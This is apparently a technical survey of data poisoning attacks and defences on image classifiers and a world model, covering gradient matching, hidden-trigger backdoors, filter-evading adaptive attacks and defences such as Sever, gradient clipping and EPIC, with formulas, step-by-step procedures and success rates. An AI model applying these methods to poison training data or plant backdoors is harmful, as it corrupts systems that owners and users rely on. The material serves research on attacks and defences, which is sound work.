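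Because MetaPoison optimises the adversarial loss directly, the attacker can change the goal by changing that loss. One version altered training images of birds so that the network would no longer recognise a chosen bird as a bird. With 10% of the data poisoned, every victim network misclassified the chosen bird. Lowering accuracy across a whole test set is much harder than changing one prediction, and when Huang and colleagues tried it with MetaPoison, the error rate rose by only a few percentage points.

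The main drawback was the amount of computation required. Making 500 poison images for CIFAR-10 took about six hours on one graphics processor (GPU) with a small network. Geiping and colleagues estimated that the procedure takes as much computation as nearly 8,900 epochs of ordinary training, and that poisoning ImageNet this way would occupy a GPU for more than 500 days.

### Matching the gradient

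The *Witches' Brew* attack of Geiping and colleagues does not simulate any training steps. Training on the target image with the wrong label would produce a gradient that pushes the network towards the wrong answer, but the attacker is not allowed to add that image. The attacker instead alters permitted images until their gradients push the network in the same direction.

Let g_adv be the gradient of the loss on the target with the wrong label, and let g_poison be the sum of the gradients on the poison images with their correct labels. Both are lists with one number for each parameter of the network. The attacker minimises

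B = 1 − ⟨g_adv, g_poison⟩ / (‖g_adv‖ ‖g_poison‖)

The fraction is the *cosine similarity* of the two gradients. It equals 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Dividing by the lengths leaves only the direction, which helps because gradients change greatly in size during training. On CIFAR-10, matching size as well as direction lowered the attack's success rate from 91% to 61%, although matching both worked better on very narrow networks.

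The attacker needs the images to be poisoned and one trained network with the victim's architecture. The network stays fixed throughout, and the images come from the class the attacker wants the target assigned to. The algorithm adds random changes to the images within the permitted bound ε and improves them over 250 steps. It does this from eight random starts and keeps the set with the lowest B. Since the clean images do not appear in the formula, the amount of computation depends on the number of poison images rather than the size of the dataset.

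### Why matching works, and when it should fail

Suppose the victim takes a step of size η against its own training gradient g. If κ is an upper limit on the curvature of the adversarial loss, then

L_adv(after) ≤ L_adv(before) − η⟨∇L_adv, g⟩ + η²κ‖g‖²

The middle term is the gain for the attacker from moving in a helpful direction, and the last allows for overshooting. When the angle γ between the two gradients is less than 90°, the adversarial loss is certain to fall if the step is small enough:

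ηκ < cos γ × ‖∇L_adv‖ / ‖g‖

(The last ratio is inverted in the published statement of this result but correct in the proof.) The victim's ordinary training then helps the attacker.

A small example shows how little the poison has to resemble the target. A model with parameters θ = (1, 0) gives an input x the score θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂. A positive score means "dog" (label +1) and a negative score means "fish" (label −1). The loss is half the squared difference between the score and the label, so its gradient with respect to θ is (score − label) × x. The target is a fish at (−0.1, 1). Its score is −0.1, so the model classifies it correctly. If it were labelled +1, its gradient would be −1.1 × (−0.1, 1) = (0.11, −1.1).

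| Training example, labelled "dog" | Gradient | Cosine with the target's gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered dog at (0.6, 0) | (−0.24, 0) | −0.10 |
| Poisoned dog at (0.6, 0.3) | (−0.24, −0.12) | 0.36 |

Training on the unaltered dog pushes the target's score slightly further towards "fish". With η = 0.1, one update on the poisoned dog instead moves θ to (1.024, 0.012) and raises the target's score from −0.1 to about −0.09. After 14 such updates the score is positive, and the model classifies the fish as a dog. The poison is still about one unit away from the target, so the two have not collided.

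The argument depends on the gradient of the whole batch, but the attacker controls only the poison's contribution to it. If the batch also contains a second, correctly labelled fish at (−0.1, 0.9), that fish's gradient at the starting parameters is (−0.09, 0.81). This is nearly opposite to the gradient the attacker wants, and the attacker would need nine copies of the poison to outweigh it. The attacker also aligns the gradients at only one setting of the parameters. In the example, the cosine stays at 0.36 because neither gradient changes direction, but in a deep network both gradients change direction.

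Geiping and colleagues checked this by measuring the alignment while training a ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image network. The average cosine between the batch gradient and the adversarial gradient stayed positive throughout training on poisoned data, but on clean data it turned negative after the first phase. This is good evidence that the poison kept working as the parameters changed, at least for the network they measured.

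They also claim that continued alignment drives the adversarial loss to a point where its gradient is zero, but this does not follow. The proof assumes that the victim's steps are always as large as their upper limit, when in fact they shrink to zero as the victim fits its data. In the example, training on the poison alone stops at θ ≈ (1.53, 0.27), where the target's score is 0.11, although the adversarial loss would keep falling until the score reached 1. The attack succeeds here only because the score has crossed zero. With a weaker poison, training could stop before the score crossed zero.

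### CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

For CIFAR-10, Geiping and colleagues drew ten random targets, made poison for each and trained eight networks from scratch on each poisoned dataset. They poisoned 1% of the images and used data augmentation and other standard training settings. To compare objectives fairly, they ran feature collision and Bullseye Polytope inside their own procedure, but they ran MetaPoison with its original code.

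| Objective | Six-layer network, ε = 32 | ResNet-18, ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | 86% | 90% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 79% | 4% |
| Feature collision | 53% | 1% |
| MetaPoison | 35% (with ε = 16) | 43% |

Feature-based attacks can work on a small network trained from scratch if the attacker may make large changes, but they almost never work on a deeper network with a tighter bound on those changes. The ranking is more reliable than the exact figures, because the tests used only ten targets and some images are much easier to attack than others. Standardised re-tests also gave lower success rates under a tighter bound.

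Much of the success came from anticipating data augmentation, a routine part of training. Poison optimised without augmentation worked every time on victims who trained without it, but only 32.5% of the time on victims who used it. Geiping and colleagues then applied random shifts and flips to the poison while optimising it, and differentiated through those operations. Success rose to 91%.

ImageNet was the first full-sized test. Geiping and colleagues poisoned 0.05% of the training images, about 600 pictures, and changed no pixel value by more than 8. A ResNet-18 trained from scratch on these data misclassified the target 80% of the time. The poison took less than four GPU hours to make, and the attackers could download a trained ImageNet classifier instead of training their own. They used ten targets with one training run each, so the 80% is a rough estimate.

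The attack still succeeded in all five runs when a random half of the ImageNet training data, including some of the poison, was missing, and in three of five when 70% was missing. It was weaker against Cloud AutoML, where, even with ε raised to 32, the attacker's class was the top prediction in only one of five runs, though it was among the top five predictions in all of them.

These success rates were measured with the image classifiers and training methods of 2020. They show that clean-label poisoning could work on a model trained from scratch, but they do not estimate how often the attack would work on a current system, which may also have defences that inspect gradients.

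### From one target to a trigger

Gradient matching becomes harder as the number of targets grows, because each target has its own gradient and the same poison has to match them all. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the success rate per target fell from 90% with one target to 65% with two and 36% with four.

*Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) replaced the fixed target with a *hidden-trigger* backdoor. In this kind of backdoor, the training images carry only small, scattered changes, and the attacker adds the trigger to an input only after training. An ordinary backdoor puts the trigger in the training images, where an inspector might notice it.

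The attacker adds the trigger to a set of images from one class and computes the average gradient that would train the network to assign them to the attacker's chosen class. The attacker then alters the poison images, which are correctly labelled and do not contain the trigger, so that their training gradient matches this average. If the attack works, the trained network also misclassifies new images from the first class when they carry the trigger, because the trigger was common to all the images used to compute the average.

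*Sleeper Agent* also changed which images are poisoned, choosing those with the largest training gradients because they move the parameters most. It retrains the surrogate several times on the poison made so far, so that later changes to the poison suit a network already trained on the earlier ones. Retraining addresses a weakness of *Witches' Brew*, whose fixed network is never trained on the poison, and takes far less computation than keeping 24 networks in training.

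### Gradient matching in 2026

Researchers have since applied gradient matching to systems other than classifiers. In *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning*, Hu, Sun and Zheng (2026) used it in reinforcement learning against *world models*, networks that predict how an environment will respond to an action. A robot can use a world model to try out several actions in simulation before taking one. If errors in the predictions make a bad action look best, the robot will choose it even though nobody has tampered with its goals.

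The attacker first searches for a wrong world model that leads to poor plans while staying close to the real environment, then alters the training data to steer the victim towards that model. Each training record contains a state, an action and the next state, and the attacker changes the next state in up to 10% of the records. The attacker chooses these changes to match the gradient that would move the victim's current model towards the wrong one, using the same 1 − cosine formula. An added penalty keeps each change about as large as the victim's normal prediction errors, so that the altered records do not stand out.

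In the main experiments, the attacker knows the architecture, the pretrained parameters and the loss, and can write to the victim's fine-tuning records. These conditions suit gradient matching well because fine-tuning starts from the same parameters at which the attacker computed the gradients. The *Witches' Brew* attacker had to rely on the gradient alignment carrying over to a network with a different random initialization.

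With 5,000 fine-tuning records and settings chosen for stealth, the poison lowered the average reward on all 12 simulated tasks, by between 4% and 25%. The largest drop, from 637 to 478, was on a task where a dog has to run. Random changes to the same share of the records lowered that score only to 607, but on two other tasks they did more damage than the attack. Copying the wrong model's predictions straight into the records was less effective than matching gradients, which suggests that the matching itself contributed.

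The poisoned data caused only part of the intended damage. When Hu and colleagues installed the wrong world model directly, the running dog scored 270. They note that the attack's first stage searches for a harmful model without considering how easily poisoned data could produce it, and some harmful models proved much harder to produce this way than others. Adding clean records while keeping the number of poisoned ones fixed weakened the attack but did not stop it.

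## 2018–2023: when the attacker's knowledge is incomplete

Researchers mostly tested poisoning attacks on victim models that closely resembled the surrogate models used to design them. They can measure how much a piece of knowledge helps an attacker only by withholding it and seeing how often the attack still works.

### Hiding features and data

Suciu and colleagues did this with the four scales of their FAIL model (features, algorithm, instances and leverage), weakening the attacker on one scale at a time. They used StingRay, a clean-label targeted attack that they designed to work on many kinds of classifier:

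1. Train a surrogate on whatever data and features are available.
2. Find a training example that is close to the target and already has the label the attacker wants.
3. Alter it slightly so that it shares more of the target's features.
4. Add it to the surrogate's training data, and repeat until the surrogate misclassifies the target or the budget runs out.

One of StingRay's targets was an Android malware detector, a linear SVM with 545,333 yes-or-no features, such as whether an app asks for access to the user's contacts. To make a malicious app pass as harmless, StingRay copied ten of its features into each of up to 425 harmless apps, or 0.5% of the training set. Suciu and colleagues also built thousands of such apps and submitted them to VirusTotal, a service that runs many antivirus scanners. Of the apps made from ones that VirusTotal had rated harmless, 89% were still rated harmless,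 so an attacker could expect most of the poison to be labeled harmless.

Hiding features from the attacker nearly stopped the attack. Attackers who knew a fifth of the features succeeded on 79% of targets in tests on their own surrogate model, but on at most 5% against the real detector. An attacker who can test poison only on a surrogate would not expect this failure. Knowing three-fifths of the features raised the real success rate only to 13%.

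Partial knowledge weakened the attack much less against a CIFAR-10 image classifier than against the linear SVM malware detector. The attack worked on up to 67% of targets when the attacker saw only the central 39% of each image, 68% when the surrogate had fewer layers than the victim, and 76% when the attacker had 70% of the training images. This may be because the middle of an image usually shows its subject. A linear SVM gives each feature its own weight, so features unknown to the attacker can keep the target classified as malware.

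The image classifier was also unusually vulnerable. It had trained on clean data and then updated on batches in which between an eighth and all of the images were poisoned. The attacker's chosen class was the one the surrogate already ranked second most likely. These results are weak evidence of how the attack would affect a victim that trains from scratch.

Limits on what an attacker can change matter separately from limits on what the attacker knows. Another victim model used Twitter posts and public databases to predict which software flaws criminals would exploit. An attacker can post misleading tweets about a flaw, but cannot edit the databases or add new flaws to the training set. Suciu and colleagues measured the effect of such limits on an evasion attack by preventing the attacker from changing part of each image. The success rate fell sharply when the attacker could change only a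 small part, but above a certain point more control made no difference.

### Why poison transfers

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, worked out which properties of two models determine whether poison made on one will harm the other. They studied indiscriminate attacks. Write g for the gradient of the victim's loss on clean examples with respect to the contents of the poison point, and ĝ for the same gradient computed on the surrogate. These are slopes for the pixels of the poison, as in the SVM attack. (*Witches' Brew* compares slopes for the network's parameters.)

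An attacker who can move the poison point a distance ε will move it along ĝ, the best direction for the surrogate. For a small move, the victim's loss rises by about

ε‖g‖ cos φ

where φ is the angle between g and ĝ. The length ‖g‖ depends only on the victim and measures how easily poison can harm it. The cosine, which Demontis and colleagues call *gradient alignment*, measures how well the surrogate stands in for the victim.

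Suppose the poison has two pixels, and the victim's slopes are (3, 4). An attacker who knows this can raise the victim's loss by 5ε. If the surrogate's slopes are (2, 0), the attacker changes only the first pixel and raises the loss by 3ε, or 60% as much. If the surrogate's slopes are (4, −3), they are at 90° to the victim's, and the poison has no effect on the victim's loss, to a first approximation.

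Demontis and colleagues also measured how much a surrogate's loss varies across training samples drawn from the same distribution. If the loss varies a lot, the attacker may find a maximum that exists only for that surrogate's training sample.

Experiments testing these ideas used handwritten digits and photographs of faces, with training sets of 300 to 500 images and up to 20% poison. Models with strong *regularisation*, a heavy penalty on complexity, had smaller gradients and were harder to poison than weakly regularised models of the same kind. For poisoning, the best surrogates generally had about as much regularisation as the victim, and good alignment mattered more than a stable loss. In evasion attacks, the simplest surrogates transferred best on average.

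In some cases, poison optimised against a surrogate did more damage than poison optimised against the victim. Demontis and colleagues think a smoother surrogate can help the attacker avoid poor local maxima. Full knowledge of the victim therefore does not guarantee the strongest attack if the attacker's optimisation method is imperfect.

An attacker cannot compute the alignment without the victim's gradient, so the practical advice is to find out how strongly the victim is regularised and regularise the surrogate equally. The evidence for this advice comes from fairly simple surrogates, all of them SVMs, logistic regression or ridge classifiers (linear models with a squared loss). Neural networks were tested only as victims, and they were resistant to poison made on strongly regularised linear surrogates.

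### The same test for every attack

Attacks on deep networks were hard to compare because each paper used its own networks, budgets and training settings. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, rebuilt four attacks in roughly their original settings and then changed one condition at a time. Two were the feature collision and convex polytope attacks, and two were backdoors. The clean-label backdoor puts a small visible patch in the poison images. The hidden-trigger backdoor gives the poison images features close to those of patched images. Each success rate comes from about 100 trials with random targets and classes, so it has a standard error of up to 5 percentage points.

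| Condition | Feature collision | Convex polytope | Clean-label backdoor | Hidden-trigger backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original setting | 92% | 88% | 86% | 69% |
| Standard pretraining | 51% | 12% | 1% | 11% |
| ResNet-18 as the victim | 4% | 88% | 80% | 18% |
| Pixel changes of at most 8 | 7% | 80% | 10% | 59% |
| Pretraining on a different dataset | 16% | 100% | 2% | 25% |
| Architecture the attacker didn't use | 4% | 16% | 86% | 2% |

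Two entries match the original setting because, in that setting, the convex polytope attack already used a ResNet-18 and the clean-label backdoor was already tested against a different architecture. The paper's main text gives 19% instead of 12% for the convex polytope attack under standard pretraining.

"Standard pretraining" combines three common practices: rescaling the pixel values, data augmentation, and stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum. The original tests of the feature collision and convex polytope attacks used Adam, an update rule that rescales each parameter's step. Schwarzschild and colleagues conclude that networks trained with SGD are significantly harder to poison, but their figures support this for only one of the two attacks. With rescaling and augmentation in place, switching from Adam to SGD lowered the success rate of the convex polytope attack from 37% to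 12% but raised that of feature collision from 42% to 51%, so most of the drop in feature collision's success came from rescaling and augmentation.

Attack success also depended on the size of the training set, even with the poison fraction fixed at 1%. As the set grew from 500 images to 50,000, the convex polytope attack's success rate fell from 100% to 26%, while the clean-label backdoor's rose from 6% to 92%.

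The attacker also needed the exact target image. Flipping it left to right cut the success rate of feature collision to 7% and that of the convex polytope attack to 40%. An attacker who wants a camera system to overlook a particular car can't know exactly how the car will appear in the image.

Schwarzschild and colleagues set up a common benchmark in which no pixel could change by more than 8 on the 0–255 scale. In one test, the victim trained only its last layer, on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images that included 25 poison images. Bullseye Polytope succeeded 85% of the time when the attacker had the victim's frozen layers, and 8.5% of the time against two other architectures.

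When models were trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 with 500 poison images among 50,000, *Witches' Brew* had an average success rate of 26%, and no other attack in the benchmark exceeded 3%. Its success rate was 45% on ResNet-18, the architecture the attacker had, but 25% on MobileNetV2 and 8% on VGG11. On TinyImageNet, a set of 100,000 small photographs in 200 classes, Bullseye Polytope reached 44% from scratch and *Witches' Brew* 32%, though with only 25 trials each, that difference could be chance.

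Even these budgets may overstate how much of the training data an attacker could control. When Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for each CIFAR-10 class, the largest source supplied between 5 and 14 of the first 100 results. An attacker who controlled 10% of one class in a 1,000-class dataset would control only 0.01% of the whole dataset.

### Training on several surrogates

Attackers who don't know the victim's model can make poison that works on many models at once. Some of the attacks already used multiple surrogate models, random restarts or augmented poison images for this purpose. Schwarzschild and colleagues measured how much using several surrogate architectures helps when the victim trains only the last layer of its model.

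| Attack and number of poison images | Victim's network known | Victim's network unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Feature collision, one surrogate, 50 | 23% | 7% |
| Feature collision, several surrogates, 50 | 17% | 19.5% |
| Feature collision, one surrogate, 250 | 93% | 17% |
| Feature collision, several surrogates, 250 | 79% | 69% |
| Convex polytope, one surrogate, 250 | 49% | 5% |
| Convex polytope, several surrogates, 250 | 47% | 37% |

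Using several surrogates makes the attack slightly less effective when the attacker knows the victim's network, but much more effective when the attacker doesn't. The best result needed 250 poison images, though, or 10% of the victim's training set. The method also multiplies the computation, since the attacker has to train every surrogate and optimise the poison against all of them.

### Poison for a neighbourhood of models

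In *Sharpness-Aware Data Poisoning Attack*, He, Xu and colleagues (2023) looked for a way to prepare for an unknown victim that takes less computation. Ideally, the attacker would find the model on which the attack works worst, among all those that fit the poisoned data well, and improve the poison for that model. Searching them all is infeasible, so they search only a small neighbourhood of one trained model.

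With L_adv again standing for the adversarial loss, the attacker has to

minimise, over all permitted P, the largest value of L_adv(θ\* + v) with ‖v‖ ≤ ρ,

where θ\* minimises the training loss on D and P together. The vector v is a small shift in the parameters and ρ, which He and colleagues set to 0.05, limits its length. The name comes from *sharpness*, a measure of how quickly a model's loss rises when its parameters move slightly.

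Suppose one set of poison gives an adversarial loss of 0.1 at θ\* but 2 at a nearby point, while another gives 0.3 at θ\* and never more than 0.4 nearby. An ordinary attack minimizes the loss at θ\*, so it would select the first set. The sharpness-aware attack minimizes the highest loss around θ\*, so it would select the second, which should be less sensitive to where the victim's training ends.

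The method adds little computation to gradient matching. The adversarial loss rises fastest along its own gradient, so the worst shift is approximately

v = ρ∇L_adv(θ\*) / ‖∇L_adv(θ\*)‖

The attacker computes this shift, evaluates the adversarial gradient at θ\* + v instead of θ\*, and matches the poison's gradient to it as before.

He and colleagues poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10, made the poison on ResNet-18 and trained the victims from scratch. The sharpness-aware version raised the success rate of gradient matching from 73% to 80% with pixel changes of up to 16, and from 35% to 48% with changes of up to 8. Geiping and colleagues had reported 90% for ordinary gradient matching. He and colleagues attribute their lower figure of 73% to training for 160 epochs instead of 40, so poison can also lose some of its effect when the victim trains for longer.

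The gains persisted when the victim's training differed from what the attacker had expected. The success rate rose from 80% to 85% against victims that used Adam, and from 58% to 66% against victims that used *mixup*, which blends pairs of training images and their labels. Against other architectures, it rose from 69% to 75% on MobileNetV2, from 43% to 48% on VGG11, and from 36% to 42% on a pretrained vision transformer, which has a quite different design.

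Those improvements are consistent but small compared with the loss from guessing the wrong architecture. The ordinary attack lost 30 percentage points in moving from ResNet-18 to VGG11, and the sharpness-aware version recovered about 5 of them. The neighbourhood contains only models with the surrogate's own architecture, and He and colleagues acknowledge that their approximation does not explicitly account for other architectures. It also covers only small shifts in the parameters, while a network trained from a new random start can end up much further away. The experiments therefore support the method better than the worst-case argument does.

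He and colleagues also compared their method with attacks that use several surrogate architectures and random restarts. It did better than small collections of surrogates and about as well as larger ones, which took much longer to run.

### What each piece of knowledge was worth

The table compares attack success when the attacker's assumption was right and when it was wrong. Conditions differ between rows, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

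| Attack | Knowledge assumed | Assumption right | Assumption wrong | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StingRay on malware | All features | 79% on the attacker's own surrogate | At most 5% with a fifth of the features | Suciu and colleagues |
| Feature collision | Architecture | 92% | 4% | Schwarzschild and colleagues |
| Feature collision | Exact target image | 92% | 7% | Schwarzschild and colleagues |
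| Convex polytope | Architecture | 88% | 16% | Schwarzschild and colleagues |
| Convex polytope | Exact target image | 88% | 40% | Schwarzschild and colleagues |
| Bullseye Polytope | Frozen layers | 85% | 8.5% | Schwarzschild and colleagues |
| Gradient matching | No data augmentation | 100% | 32.5% | Geiping and colleagues |
| Gradient matching, changes up to 8 | Architecture | 45% | 8–25% | Schwarzschild and colleagues |
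| Gradient matching, changes up to 16 | Architecture | 73% | 36–69% | He and colleagues |
| Sharpness-aware gradient matching | Architecture | 80% | 42–75% | He and colleagues |

The table has no rows for the starting parameters or the order of examples because the attackers never knew them in the tests that trained victims from scratch. Gradient matching evidently works without knowledge of either. It also works much better after some changes of architecture than after others, so a test on one unfamiliar network is poor evidence of how well poison transfers.

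### Easy and hard targets

Average success rates also depend on which targets the researchers pick. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, used gradient matching on 100 CIFAR-10 photographs of planes, trying to get each one misclassified as each of the other nine classes. With 1% of the training data poisoned and eight training runs per attack, the average success rate was 79%. About 59% of the attacks worked in every run, while 17% worked in less than 40% of runs.

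To predict which targets would be hard to attack, Xu and colleagues trained 100 clean networks for 40 epochs each and counted how often the networks classified each image correctly during training. The attack succeeded 47% of the time on the plane images that the networks most consistently got right, and 94% of the time on those they most often got wrong. A network's confidence at the end of training did not predict the attack's success.

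Some of the easy targets barely needed poisoning. Clean networks recognised one photograph of a car only 3% of the time, and in a larger set of 9,000 pairs of a target and a wrong class, the clean model already assigned the target to that class in 1,135. For randomly chosen planes, the measure correlated only weakly (−0.14) with the success of gradient matching. On TinyImageNet, the targets rated hardest were easier to attack than those rated easiest, which Xu and colleagues attribute to networks that had not learned the task well enough.

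Their attacker knew the clean training data, the architecture and the training procedure, so even the 47% assumes full knowledge of all three. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) compares two simpler attacks and leaves partial knowledge to future work. The choice of target matters more when poison is scarce. On photographs of dogs, Xu and colleagues found that hard and easy targets differed little with 1% poison (96% and 99%) but widely with 0.1% (26% and 66%).

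## 2017–2026: filtering the data and changing the update rule

Most of the victim models discussed so far were trained on all the data they received. A defender can instead remove suspicious points before training, limit how far any one example moves the parameters, alter the examples so that the attacker cannot predict their gradients, or try to undo the damage afterwards. None of these defences has a proof that covers every attack, so the evidence for them is mainly experimental. Experiments are far more convincing if they include an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence.

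### Filters

Filtering relies on poison looking different from clean data. The defender scores how unusual each training point is, discards the highest-scoring points in each class, and trains on the rest. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) tested five filters that cover the common approaches.

| Filter | Points it removes |
|---|---|
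| Distance | Those far from the average of their class |
| Slab | Those far from their class average, measured only along the line that joins the two class averages |
| Loss | Those that a model trained on all the data fits badly |
| Singular-value | Those that the data's few main directions of variation describe badly |
| Nearest-neighbour | Those far from their fifth-nearest neighbour |

Filters for deep networks usually examine the network's internal features instead of the raw inputs. *Deep k-NN* removes an image if its label differs from the most common label among its neighbours in feature space. *Activation clustering* splits each class into two groups and removes the smaller one. *Spectral signatures* finds the direction in which the features of a class vary most and removes the points that lie furthest along it.

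The five filters stopped every existing attack that Koh and colleagues tried, but those attacks weren't designed to evade them. Koh and colleagues then designed attacks in which the attacker looks for the most damaging poison among the points that would pass the filters. With 3% poison, these attacks raised the error of a linear spam filter from 3% to 24%, and that of a linear classifier of film reviews from 12% to 29%, even with the filters in place. The attacker knew the clean training data, the test data and the victim's training procedure, but the attacks were still strong without knowledge of the test data.

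The one-parameter model shows why filters can fail. With 99 clean points at an answer of 1, an attacker can raise the best fit to 1.5 by adding one point with an answer of 51 or 11 points with an answer of 6. A nearest-neighbour filter removes the lone point at 51, but the 11 points all pass because each has ten others in the same place. A filter that removes answers more than 2 away from the median would catch both versions. The attacker can still reach 1.5 by using answers of 3, but this takes 33 poison points, which is a quarter of the enlarged training set instead of a tenth. A 2017 proof uses this kind of reasoning to put a limit on the damage.

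A defender also cannot rely on poison having a high loss. Koh and colleagues found poison that the poisoned model fits well, so a loss filter does not detect it. They also found that increasing regularisation can make a model easier to poison, because the model becomes less able to fit the few poison points, which then continue to influence its parameters. Demontis and colleagues had found strongly regularised models harder to poison. Given these mixed results, regularisation alone is not a dependable defence.

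### Removing outlying gradients

Distance filters get weaker as the number of features grows. If each of 10,000 independent features varies by about 1, a typical clean point is about 100 from the average, since √10,000 = 100. An attacker could put all of that distance into a single feature of a poison point, and the point's distance would still look normal. If 1% of the points were poisoned this way, they would shift the average of that feature by 1, which is as much as the feature normally varies.

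Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Sever*, therefore looked for the direction in which the poison stands out, and they looked for it in the gradients. To change the trained model much, a small group of points must have large gradients that point in a consistent direction. Their method, Sever, can be added to almost any learner:

1. Train the model as usual.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss on each training example at the trained parameters, and subtract the average gradient.
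3. Find the direction in which these gradients vary most.
4. Score each example by the square of its gradient's component in that direction.
5. If the scores add up to more than a set threshold, draw a random cut-off between zero and the highest score, remove every example at or above it, and return to step 1. Otherwise stop.

In the one-parameter model with a single poison point at 6, the best fit is 1.05. The clean points have gradients of 0.05 and the poison has a gradient of −4.95, so their Sever scores are 0.0025 and 24.5. Sever always removes the poison, and there is about a 1 in 10,000 chance that the cut-off is low enough to remove the clean points too. Sever also removes the 11 copies that got past the nearest-neighbour filter, because they move the fit to 1.5, where each copy scores 20.25 and each clean point scores 0.25.

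Sever has a conditional proof. Suppose the clean examples' gradients vary by at most σ in every direction, at all parameter settings, and the poison fraction is p. Then, with a probability of at least 90%, Sever ends at parameters where the gradient of the true loss has length at most a constant times σ√p, plus the learner's own error. The number of parameters does not appear in this bound. If the loss is convex, the bound means that the model is close to the best one. It guarantees much less for a deep network, which can have a gradient near zero on clean data and still misclassify one chosen image.

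On a spam dataset with 1% poison, Sever had an error of 7.4%, compared with 13.4% to 20.5% for other filters and 3% without poison. On a drug-design dataset with 10% poison, its mean squared error was 1.42, compared with 1.51 to 2.33 for the others and 1.23 without poison. Diakonikolas and colleagues' tests included the attacks of Koh and colleagues, which are a harder test than ordinary poison because they had been adapted to the five common filters. Poison adapted to Sever's own gradient scores could do more damage.

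### Clipping and noise

Sever trains first and removes points afterwards. *Gradient shaping* changes the update rule itself. At each step, the learner shortens any example's gradient that is longer than a limit C, averages the results over the batch of b examples, and adds random noise:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η [ (1/b) Σᵢ gᵢ min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) + noise ]

If the poison point at 6 is alone in its batch and C = 1, clipping shortens its gradient from −5 to −1. Before any noise, the update moves w from 1 to 1.1 instead of 1.5. Differentially private training is based on the same method and, with enough noise, also gives a formal guarantee.

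The defence lowers accuracy because the learner also clips and adds noise to the clean gradients. In *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022) tested a version that Hong and colleagues had proposed in 2020. It cut the success of gradient matching on CIFAR-10 from 45% to 2%, but also reduced test accuracy from 95% to 81%. Milder settings would reduce accuracy less, but they would probably also protect less, since clipping limits a gradient's length and gradient matching works through its direction. Yang and colleagues point out that gradient matching had already succeeded against differentially private training. They also cite Veldanda and Garg's 2020 adaptive attack, which gets around gradient shaping by modifying the gradient signals while making the poison.

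### Dropping isolated gradients

Yang and colleagues looked for a way to use gradients with less computation, starting from the observation that most poison points do nothing. They took sets of 500 poison images made by gradient matching and searched for the smallest subset that made the attack work. They call the images in this subset *effective* poisons. Effective poisons were only about 8% of the images when the victim trained from scratch, but about 90% when the victim trained only the last layer on poison made with Bullseye Polytope.

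Their explanation is that an attacker who can change each pixel only slightly cannot give most images a gradient close to the target's, especially when the gradient has one entry per network parameter. In the few images where this works, the gradient at first resembles those of the image's own class, then moves towards the target's during training. Because each effective poison starts from a different image, its gradient follows a different path, and for part of training it resembles neither those of its class nor those of the other effective poisons.

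Their method, EPIC, removes examples that are isolated in this way:

1. Train normally for a warm-up period of 10 to 30 epochs.
2. For every example, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input of the last layer, which is a cheap substitute for the full gradient.
3. In each class, choose a set of representative examples, called *medoids*, so that every example has a gradient close to that of at least one medoid. The medoids make up 10% to 30% of the data.
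4. Assign every example to its closest medoid, and drop any medoid that has no other example assigned to it.
5. Train on the remaining data for a few more epochs, then return to step 2.

When Yang and colleagues instead dropped the examples with the highest loss or the lowest confidence, they removed more clean images and missed many of the effective poisons.

The table shows results for five attacks. Yang and colleagues used 100 poisoned datasets for gradient matching and for Bullseye Polytope on the last layer, and 20 for each of the others.

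| Attack | What the victim trains | Success without EPIC | Success with EPIC | Accuracy without EPIC | Accuracy with EPIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | Whole network, from scratch | 45% | 2.3% | 95.0% | 92.5% |
| Sleeper Agent | Whole network, from scratch | 79% | 12% | 94.4% | 88.3% |
| Bullseye Polytope | Last layer | 86% | 1% | 94.7% | 94.8% |
| Feature collision | Last layer | 40% | 0% | 94.7% | 94.8% |
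| Bullseye Polytope | Whole network, fine-tuned | 80% | 0% | 92.2% | 92.4% |

The gradient matching row uses medoids for 10% of the data. Using 20% lowered the attack's success to 1% and accuracy to 89.7%.

Yang and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, training with EPIC lowers the loss in much the same way as training on the full dataset. This proof concerns the model's quality and does not rule out successful poisoning.

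Yang and colleagues did not test EPIC against an adaptive attack. They say such an attack would need effective poisons whose gradients stay close together during training. They argue that making these would take a prohibitive amount of computation and might weaken the poison, but they leave open whether a careful choice of starting images would be enough.

Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) later got more mixed results in *SAGE*, when they ran EPIC on 20 versions of CIFAR-10 poisoned by gradient matching. EPIC reduced the attack's success rate from 75% to 10%, but it discarded 39% of the training set, and accuracy fell from 95% to 88%. It discarded only 58 of the 500 poison images. Because it removed clean images at a higher rate than poison images, the poison fraction rose from 1% to about 1.4%.

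This fits the claim that only a few dozen poison images matter, provided EPIC found the right ones. Discarding so much data may instead have disrupted the attack by itself. That seems less likely, since gradient matching had still worked on ImageNet after a random half of the training data was removed, but Han and colleagues did not test it. The two papers report different results on TinyImageNet. Yang and colleagues reported that EPIC cut the success rate of Bullseye Polytope from 40% to 0% in ten trials. Han and colleagues ran 20 trials and found no change from 30%.

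### Making gradients harder to predict

Data augmentation can also serve as a defence, because the network trains on altered versions of the images the attacker optimised, and the resulting gradient may point in a different direction from the one the attacker intended. Adaptive attacks such as gradient matching and Sleeper Agent have largely overcome random shifts and flips by applying them while making the poison. Stronger augmentation gives more protection. In tests by He and colleagues, blending images with mixup lowered the success rate of gradient matching by 15 percentage points, although the attacker had not prepared for mixup.

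*Adversarial training* was first a defence against evasion. The defender alters inputs to make them as misleading as possible and trains the model to classify them correctly. In a 2021 extension, which Yang and colleagues call adversarial poisoning, the defender makes new poison throughout training and adds it to the batches, so that the network learns to resist it. This is effective but slow, because the defender has to carry out a series of small poisoning attacks.

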